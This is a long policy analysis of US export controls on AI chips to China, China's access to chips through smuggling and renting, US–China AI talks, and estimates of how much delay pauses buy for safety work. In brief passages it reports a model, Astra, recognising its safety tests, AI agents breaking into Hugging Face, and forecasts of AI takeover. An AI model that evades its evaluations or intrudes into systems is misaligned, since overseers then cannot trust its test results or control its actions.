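Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often use chips abroad that it could not import. The bureau did require a licence if the company bought a data centre's capacity or accounted for more than 50 percent of its use. Nvidia told data-centre operators to get 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. In a very large data centre, the remaining 49 percent could still be many chips.

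Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the new rule sets an absolute limit, requiring a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers the company's foreign subsidiaries and counts linked data centres as one. If a data centre refuses to say how it checks its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

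Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report those shipments monthly. Data centres that already exceed the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. A company with 750 chips like DeepSeek's could repeat V3's final training run of 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months, but it could not train a 2026 frontier model in any useful time. It could probably still rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked data centres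 for inference or small experiments, which do not need one large cluster.

### The bills attached to the defence bill

Congress may soon put stricter controls into law, which would make it harder for a president to trade them away. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three bills in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders.

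- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then apply American controls to foreign companies. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one lets them do so with US permission.

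Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, and its leaders had not released the final text. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so all three measures have a good chance of becoming law. But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so a fight over that part of the package is less likely.

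A fourth measure, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), the act would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

### Evidence that the controls hold China back

The United States has much more computing power than China, though estimates of the difference vary. In a May 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found about 75 percent of total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity and would have missed clusters that operators keep secret. In late 2025 the Institute for Progress forecast that, with no exports or smuggling, the American advantage in AI computing power produced during 2026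 would be 21- to 49-fold. Epoch AI counted chips accumulated over several years, whereas the Institute for Progress counted one year's production and assumed perfect enforcement.

The gap between models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best downloadable models with the best closed models available to the public. The leading downloadable models are Chinese, so this comparison and a similar one by Epoch AI give an idea of the gap between the countries.

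| Measure | Period or date | How far the Chinese models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of general capabilities | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| ChinaTalk's estimate | 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka's calculation from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

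These figures could differ because of the choice of tests as well as real changes over time. All of them may understate the American lead, because companies sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

None of them shows how good Chinese models would be if the United States had never restricted chips. In his June essay, Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described access to advanced chips as the main factor the United States can control. Anthropic knows the industry well, but it also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from holding them back.

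The behaviour of Chinese companies is more convincing evidence. In November 2026, Reuters reported that they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared Washington would soon restrict it. They would have had little reason to hurry if they could easily get equally good chips at home.

### Why fewer chips cost only a few months

A country with a tenth of the computing power is not ten years behind, because the computing power behind frontier models grows so fast. Suppose effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, grows by a factor of g each year. A developer with 1/R of the leader's effective compute then reaches the leader's present level after

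delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

If training compute grows fivefold a year and software becomes ten times as efficient each year, which was Ho's central guess, g is 50. A tenfold shortage of chips then delays the follower by ln 10 ÷ ln 50 ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months. If software improves only threefold a year, g is 15 and the delay is about ten months. The calculation assumes that the follower grows as fast as the leader and has equally good software. It therefore cannot show that chips alone explain the measured gap, but it shows that a large shortage is compatible with a short delay.

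National chip totals are also a poor guide to the size of a single training run. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one model, while American companies use many of theirs to serve customers and run experiments. China could then have a model nearly as good but only enough chips to run far fewer copies of it. Benchmarks do not measure this difference. It will matter more if AI agents take over research, because the number of agents a company can run depends on its chips.

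Copying American work saves Chinese developers computing power too, which narrows the gap in models further.

Amodei argued that the controls became more important after DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost in early 2025, though some people concluded that they had failed. He told Schneider that many companies would soon be able to produce models of that quality cheaply, and that they would also spend much more to train far more powerful ones. On this view, a developer can use efficient methods to catch up with last year's models but still needs a large supply of chips to reach the frontier.

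The formula also poses a problem for the safety argument, because the leader has less time for safety work when models improve faster. If AI research sped up so much in both countries that two years of progress took one, g would rise from 50 to 2,500, and a tenfold advantage in chips would be worth only three and a half months.

### How chips and computing power leak

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had conceded in closed-door testimony two days earlier that some chips had been diverted. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any or broken export laws. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the chips had reached China through "our customers’ customers’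 customer" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled some of them to China. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof, but its general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after trouble inspecting some shipments. Huang had every reason to play down smuggling, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens, though it does not show how many chips are involved.

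Other reports suggest that leaked chips reach important users. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell-generation B300 chips turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. A Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October despite being on the US blacklist, according to Khaleej Times. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the controls failed to keep the most advanced chips from several of China's leading developers, though they could have rented the chips in other countries rather than smuggled them.

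Renting may be the larger gap in the controls. Business Standard cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Under the formula above, with a growth factor of 50, losing a quarter of their computing power would delay Chinese developers by about one month if the loss affected all their work equally. The delay would be longer if they do much of their frontier training on rented chips. Losing half of their training compute, for example, would delay them by about two months.

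Enforcement is difficult because the bureau cannot track a chip after its sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip, detect shipments through third countries, and prevent access through cloud services. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

The tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act would help with the first two. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are for government audits.

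The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that supporters of chip sales see the leaks as proof that controls let chips through, not that tighter controls would work. Those who want stricter controls think the American lead is worth defending even if enforcement is imperfect.

The second group has the stronger argument on this point, because export controls can preserve a large gap in computing power even when some buyers evade them. If smuggling and renting doubled the computing power of a rival that had started with a twentieth of the leader's, the leader would still have ten times as much. But tighter rules will achieve little unless they are enforced, and both parties in Congress say the agency responsible is short of experts.

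## The case that chip restrictions make AI less safe

Some critics think chip controls would be harmful even if nobody evaded them. Under plans for a joint slowdown, the United States and China would agree on limits and check each other's chips, which is much easier while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. These critics think controls give the United States a few months' lead but damage the trust and the supply chain that such an agreement would need.

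Critics expect chip restrictions to make AI less safe in four ways. China would build its own chip industry, and outsiders could no longer cut off its supply. The American and Chinese governments would each see the other as more hostile and race harder. Chinese officials would take any offer of a joint slowdown as an attempt to hold their country back. Chinese developers who are short of chips would turn to efficient training methods and publish their models, which would make rules on computing power less useful.

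### Who makes the argument

Among well-known AI safety researchers, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to arguing that chip restrictions make AI less safe. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacked the plan for democracies to deny chips to their rivals and build powerful AI first. He thinks everyone would lose such a race because nobody knows how to control the resulting AI. He was criticizing the whole strategy, and someone could agree with him and still support export controls. In 2018, four years before the main chip controls, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that even talk of a race could lead developers to neglect safety.

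Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that they had spurred Chinese competitors and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50. His company loses sales under the controls, and his main concern is American market share. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December 2026 that US rules on advanced chips and remote access were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* in the state-run Global Times. Nvidia and the Chinese government would both gain from looser controls whether or not AI became safer, so their statements are weak evidence about safety.

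### A chip industry beyond American reach

When Nvidia cannot sell to Chinese developers, those developers have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Their orders pay for new production, and their engineers find and fix problems in the software. If the Chinese chips become good enough, an American threat to withhold chips loses its force. Verification would also become harder, because inspectors today could check the chips China declares against foreign suppliers' sales records, but for chips made in China they would depend on Chinese records.

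China was still far from that point in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, performs roughly 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 12,800 (800 × 16). That is four fifths of an H200's and a little over a third of a B200's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. He expected Huawei's output to grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

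Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar assessment in November 2026, saying that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the administration's policy and gave no production figures.

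The critics, however, are concerned about a later date. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet machine, the tool China most lacks for making advanced chips. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China negotiate their slowdown in 2029. If both timetables are roughly right, the United States could be losing control of the chip supply chain when it most needs that control.

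Defenders of the controls reply that China would have built this industry anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, years before the October 2022 controls. But the fund's third round, in 2024, was about as large as the first two combined, which is what one would expect if the controls led China to speed up an effort it had already begun.

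Weak demand for H200s in 2026 doesn't show what China would have done if it had always been able to rely on American chips. Chinese companies could buy the H200 legally and mostly didn't, which seems to support defenders of the restrictions. But Washington's reversals over the weaker H20 in 2025 had given Chinese buyers good reason to invest in a domestic supplier, even if imported chips were better.

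This objection also applies more to chips than to the machines that make them. A government that mainly wanted to keep China dependent could sell it chips and withhold the machines. Huawei would then lose customers, and its manufacturers would still struggle to improve. But the United States would lose much of its advantage in computing power, which is what Amodei wants the controls to protect. The decision therefore depends partly on whether a longer lead now matters more than having more bargaining power later.

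### How much the controls add to the rivalry

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a simple model of the trade-off. Each team in a race chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's advantage over the second team, relative to what a team gives up by taking full precautions. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, if a team would be as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, to 1, if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Greater enmity makes the second team more willing to take risks to overtake, so the leader drops some precautions to stay ahead.

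Suppose the lead (Δ) is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If export controls increase the lead to 0.3 without changing enmity, safety rises to 0.75. If they also double enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375. In this model, controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured enmity in this sense. The model also ignores the possibility that the teams negotiate.

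There is good evidence that China retaliates. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* reports that observers widely saw the ban as a response to new American chip controls. On 30 November 2026, two weeks after the American rule on overseas data centres, China restricted exports of certain advanced robots. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China cited national security.

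Retaliation of this kind hurts trade, but it is not evidence that Chinese developers have cut back on safety. The two governments also have other reasons for hostility, including Taiwan and tariffs. Bessent argues that American companies must stay at the frontier because Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. He could make that argument even without chip controls.

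### Why a joint slowdown can look like containment

In September, Amodei wanted to combine slower development with export controls, and warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. TechRadar reported that Beijing called the companies' proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance.

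Later statements were more welcoming. On 28 September, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, though he wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In November, a reporter asked his colleague Mao Ning about a US agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. She replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, as 曾玥 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Her objection would also apply to Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies.

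These statements suggest that exclusion troubles Chinese officials more than the idea of managing AI's risks does. They do not show whether Beijing would accept limits if the controls ended, because a government that wanted no limits could also complain about exclusion.

American officials have tried to reassure China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that Washington was not seeking the "strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026). Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, expects summits to do little to change the American decision to compete with China, and has warned against "excessive illusions" (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times).

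The effect of a slowdown would also depend on whether it limited how much each country could improve its models per year or capped how capable the models could become. An equal annual limit would keep the country that starts behind from catching up, while a shared cap would let it close the gap by the time both reached the cap. China therefore has more reason to accept a cap, and the United States has more reason to prefer an annual limit. If the United States proposed an annual limit while keeping its chip controls, it would be asking China to agree to stay behind and to help enforce that arrangement.

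### Efficient methods and open weights

A developer with few chips gains a lot from training methods that use less computing power. When it publishes them, other developers can use them too, so a fixed FLOP limit goes out of date sooner. The usual example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which was trained with relatively little computing power.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the progress in software efficiency comes from the chip shortage. Suppose software would become 10 times as efficient each year anyway, and the shortage raises that to 12 times. After three years, training would be 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been without the shortage. A regulator could compensate by setting the FLOP limit about 42 percent lower, which is a modest adjustment given that ordinary progress would already require lowering it a thousandfold. American companies also want to save computing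 power, since they can use what they save to train a better model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that his company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Critics of the controls can cite this to explain why DeepSeek worked so hard on efficiency, but it is at least as good evidence that the controls were holding the company back.

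Chip shortages may also encourage companies to release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can still attract users if they run its model on their own hardware. No government can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and limits on training don't affect people who are only running it. But companies also have other reasons to release open models. Meta had plenty of chips when it published its Llama models, and Liang said openness helped DeepSeek attract talented staff.

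The Chinese government also has diplomatic reasons to support open models. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was using open-source AI to court other countries at the time of the first US–China dialogue. Beijing would still have that motive if the chip controls ended.

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

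The draft weakens the idea that China regards export controls as inherently hostile, since China plans to use them itself. But the draft does little to reduce the risk that critics associate with open models. A dangerous Chinese model could still spread if its developer had already published it, or if officials approved its release under the simpler procedure.

### Talks while the controls stayed in force

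The two governments talked more about AI in 2026 even as both added restrictions, which suggests that the controls have not made cooperation impossible.

| Date in 2026 | Restrictions and protests | Cooperation on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | US controls remain, with some sales under licence | Trump and Xi agree to start government talks |
| September | China condemns the American calls for a slowdown | First dialogue; agreement on an incident channel and a second round in November |
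| October | China drafts controls on 23 AI technologies | No new agreement |
| 16–17 November | The US restricts chips in overseas data centres; China threatens countermeasures | Preparations for the second round continue |
| 19 November | The US rule takes effect | Trump and Xi promise more cooperation |
| 30 November–1 December | China restricts robot exports and protests against the chip rules | No new agreement |

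Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi had signed nothing on AI in May, and that by September the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not moving. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

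An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives a similar example in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An investor quoted in the same article points out that the governments still have to define an "incident" and decide who will answer on each side.

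Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described similar questions for the November round after talking to someone involved in the negotiations. It said the two sides would need a shared definition of a major risk, a list of incidents they must report, and a deadline for reporting them. The account also wanted consequences for a government that failed to report. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures would not limit how capable a model could become.

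It is not clear whether the November session took place. The Taiwanese newspaper udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed it for 27 November. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did produce something. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. ("SI", for "super intelligence",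 is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

The events of 2026 therefore suggest that chip controls don't prevent all cooperation. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that controls prevent a joint halt, because nobody has offered one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also told AFP that confidence in the American lead made Trump more willing to approve the talks. If he is right, controls that protect that lead could make some kinds of cooperation easier.

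### Trading chips for verified limits

Supporters and critics of the controls come closest to agreement on a proposal to use them in bargaining with China. The United States would relax the controls if China accepted limits on frontier training that outsiders could check, and the United States would have to accept similar limits. Supporters could see this as a use of the bargaining power the controls created, while critics could see it as a way to show that the purpose was safety.

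The United States would have to choose carefully what to offer. Few Chinese companies ordered H200s, so offering more of them would probably win few concessions. The protests about remote access and the rush to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rules changed suggest that China would value access to stronger chips much more. But those chips would also help Chinese companies train more powerful models if the agreement collapsed.

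Renting computing power would be safer than selling chips, because the operator of a data centre outside China can cut off a customer that breaks the agreement, while a government can't easily recover chips it has allowed to be exported to China. Under the November rule, the US government could in principle license large rentals to companies that admit inspectors, and withdraw the licences if the inspectors lose access.

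Trump might give this bargaining power away. In November he suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He mentioned no safety condition. The AI Overwatch Act would rule out an early sale, but it could also stop a president from trading those chips for limits on training, unless Congress included an exception.

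Safety would also have to compete with other demands. The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and China has suspended its ban on mineral exports only until 27 January 2027. American negotiators could easily trade chips for minerals or lower tariffs, as they did with chip-design software in 2025. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing chip exports separately might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That might help the governments agree on testing or incident reports, but it would make it harder to negotiate a trade of chips for limits.

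### What would settle the disagreement

Whether chip controls do more good than harm depends on how much they reduce the chance of an agreement and how well the leader uses the extra time. Lifland estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A, a verified slowdown, and a 40 percent chance under Plan C, in which the leading company spends some of its lead on safety. To compare the two effects roughly, suppose that an agreement would have a 10 percent chance without controls, and that controls would raise the Plan C figure to 42 percent. Both of these numbers are invented. Controls would then do net harm only if they cut the chance of an agreement below 4 percent. If companies used so little of the lead for safety that the Plan C figure rose only to 40.5 percent, that threshold would be about 8.6 percent.

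Washington could test the argument about substitution by guaranteeing Chinese companies access to a useful class of chips for several years. Critics of the controls would expect the companies to buy many of these chips and invest less in domestic alternatives, while defenders would expect investment to continue at much the same rate. The H200 policy was a poor test because buyers could not count on it to last.

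The United States could test the argument about containment by proposing that both countries open a few large data centres to inspection and cap the training runs in them. It could first propose this with the chip controls in place and then, if China refused, add licensed access to better chips. If China accepted the first offer, the critics would have overestimated the harm done by the controls. If it accepted only the second, the controls would have been a real obstacle to agreement, but also a useful concession to trade. If it refused both, the obstacle would probably be something else, such as a fear of spying or an unwillingness to limit its own AI.

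## How much delay each measure buys and whether delay reduces risk

Pauses, pacing and chip controls can all give safety work more time, but the amount ranges from days to decades. The steps that companies took in late 2026 will gain days or weeks, according to the most detailed estimates. Nobody has measured how much safer an extra year would make AI.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Those estimates come from a computer simulation described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its inputs include forecasts of the chips available for training and experiments, the number of people doing AI research, and how much of their work AI can do at each level of effective compute. The simulation runs through three stages:

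- AI takes over programming. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI.
- AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the modellers call research taste. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research.
- AI that does its own research produces Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work, and later superintelligence.

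Programming and experiments lead to better training methods, and better research taste gets more out of each experiment. The new methods produce a stronger AI system, which speeds up the next round of research. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress accelerates only if AI's contribution grows fast enough to compensate.

The dates depend heavily on how the modellers extrapolate the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. They assume that each doubling of that length takes less additional compute than the one before. In the December 2025 version of the model, replacing this assumption with steady exponential growth could push the Automated Coder milestone back to 2042. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project had median forecasts for that milestone between 2027 and 2030.

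METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the assumption and does not treat research taste as a separate skill. Neither simulation includes the ways AI could speed up its own progress by growing the economy.

### From days to decades

Lifland gives his group's estimates for Amodei's proposed waiting period and for the two steps that Anthropic has taken itself.

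| Measure | What the group assumed | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Applies throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
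| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

These are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is also generous, because Amodei's rule would cover only models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

A waiting period delays the later milestone more because it slows a feedback loop. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the ability of the AI models that help with it, and that this ability would grow at a rate of g a year if researchers could use each model immediately. If they have to wait w years, the growth rate falls to the value of r that satisfies

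r = g × e^(−r × w)

A 75-day wait lengthens the doubling time of AI ability from six months to about seven and a half, or from two months to about 3.3, which is two thirds longer. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is improving fastest.

Postponing pretraining gains so little time because it holds up one large run while Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods to use when the run starts. The postponement also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to one model after another. Lifland's group thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the time gained, but even five times the estimate would be only about two weeks.

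Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He and Lifland could both be right, because a company that starts selling a model six weeks late loses six weeks of sales even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

A country that stopped AI development altogether could gain more time, up to the length of its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expects domestic measures to delay development by at most a year or so, unless China chooses to slow down too. An international agreement could delay it by years and possibly decades.

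### How much AI speeds up AI research

The value of a waiting period depends partly on how much AI already contributes to its own development. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The people who made the estimate would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz also quotes a result from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).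 He was surprised mainly that so many people were surprised by these findings. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

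Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. The two figures could still be consistent. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

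The guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase in the rate of progress allows a rough estimate of how much delay a ban on using AI for AI research would cause. If progress is now running at twice the old rate, removing AI's share of the increase would leave it at about 1.2 times the old rate. A year's worth of current progress would then take about 20 months, a delay of roughly eight months. A rule that kept only the newest models out of research would cause less delay. Both measures would cause more delay as AI took over more of the work.

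Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

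METR also warned that the benchmarks could exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But further automation could make the estimate too low. METR found no obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

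If progress has doubled in speed, safety researchers have half as much time as before for each advance in capability. To give them as much time as before for the past year's advances, Anthropic would have had to spread those advances over nearly two years, adding almost a year, which is far longer than any delay in the table. Researchers would need less extra time if AI also speeds up safety research.

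The pace of model development also affects how much outsiders can learn during a waiting period. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. An investigation as long as METR's would fit within a 90-day waiting period, but not a 14-day or 60-day one.

### What safety work gains from time

Some safety work, such as applying existing monitoring to every test or fixing internal vulnerabilities, depends more on staff and attention than on time, so a company can speed it up by assigning more people. A delay can free those people from other projects and give them a more stable system to secure. But the number of fixes does not show how much less likely a serious failure has become.

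More time does not reliably improve testing. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on Astra. The results remained inconclusive because Astra could often recognise the tests. Running the same tests for another month would probably not have helped. OpenAI needed better tests, and nobody can reliably predict how long it takes to invent them.

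Better models help some of this research and hinder the rest. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

A pause would therefore be most useful after models begin to show dangerous behaviour but before they can defeat the available tests. The 2026 models fit that description better than GPT-4 did, though Astra's test results suggest this period may be short.

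The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin by roughly the time an Automated Coder arrives, but its members disagree about whether it should start now. Starting early mostly lengthens the period before AI can automate programming, and could reduce the American lead. But it would give regulators practice and make later limits easier to impose. If American companies are still easy to steal from, slowing down while they improve security could even increase the American lead, because Chinese companies would have less to steal.

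Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature ways of managing AI risks. He preferred that companies adopt rough safeguards early, find out what goes wrong and revise them. His argument is a reason to favour pacing over a halt, because pacing would let companies keep trying out their safeguards on new models.

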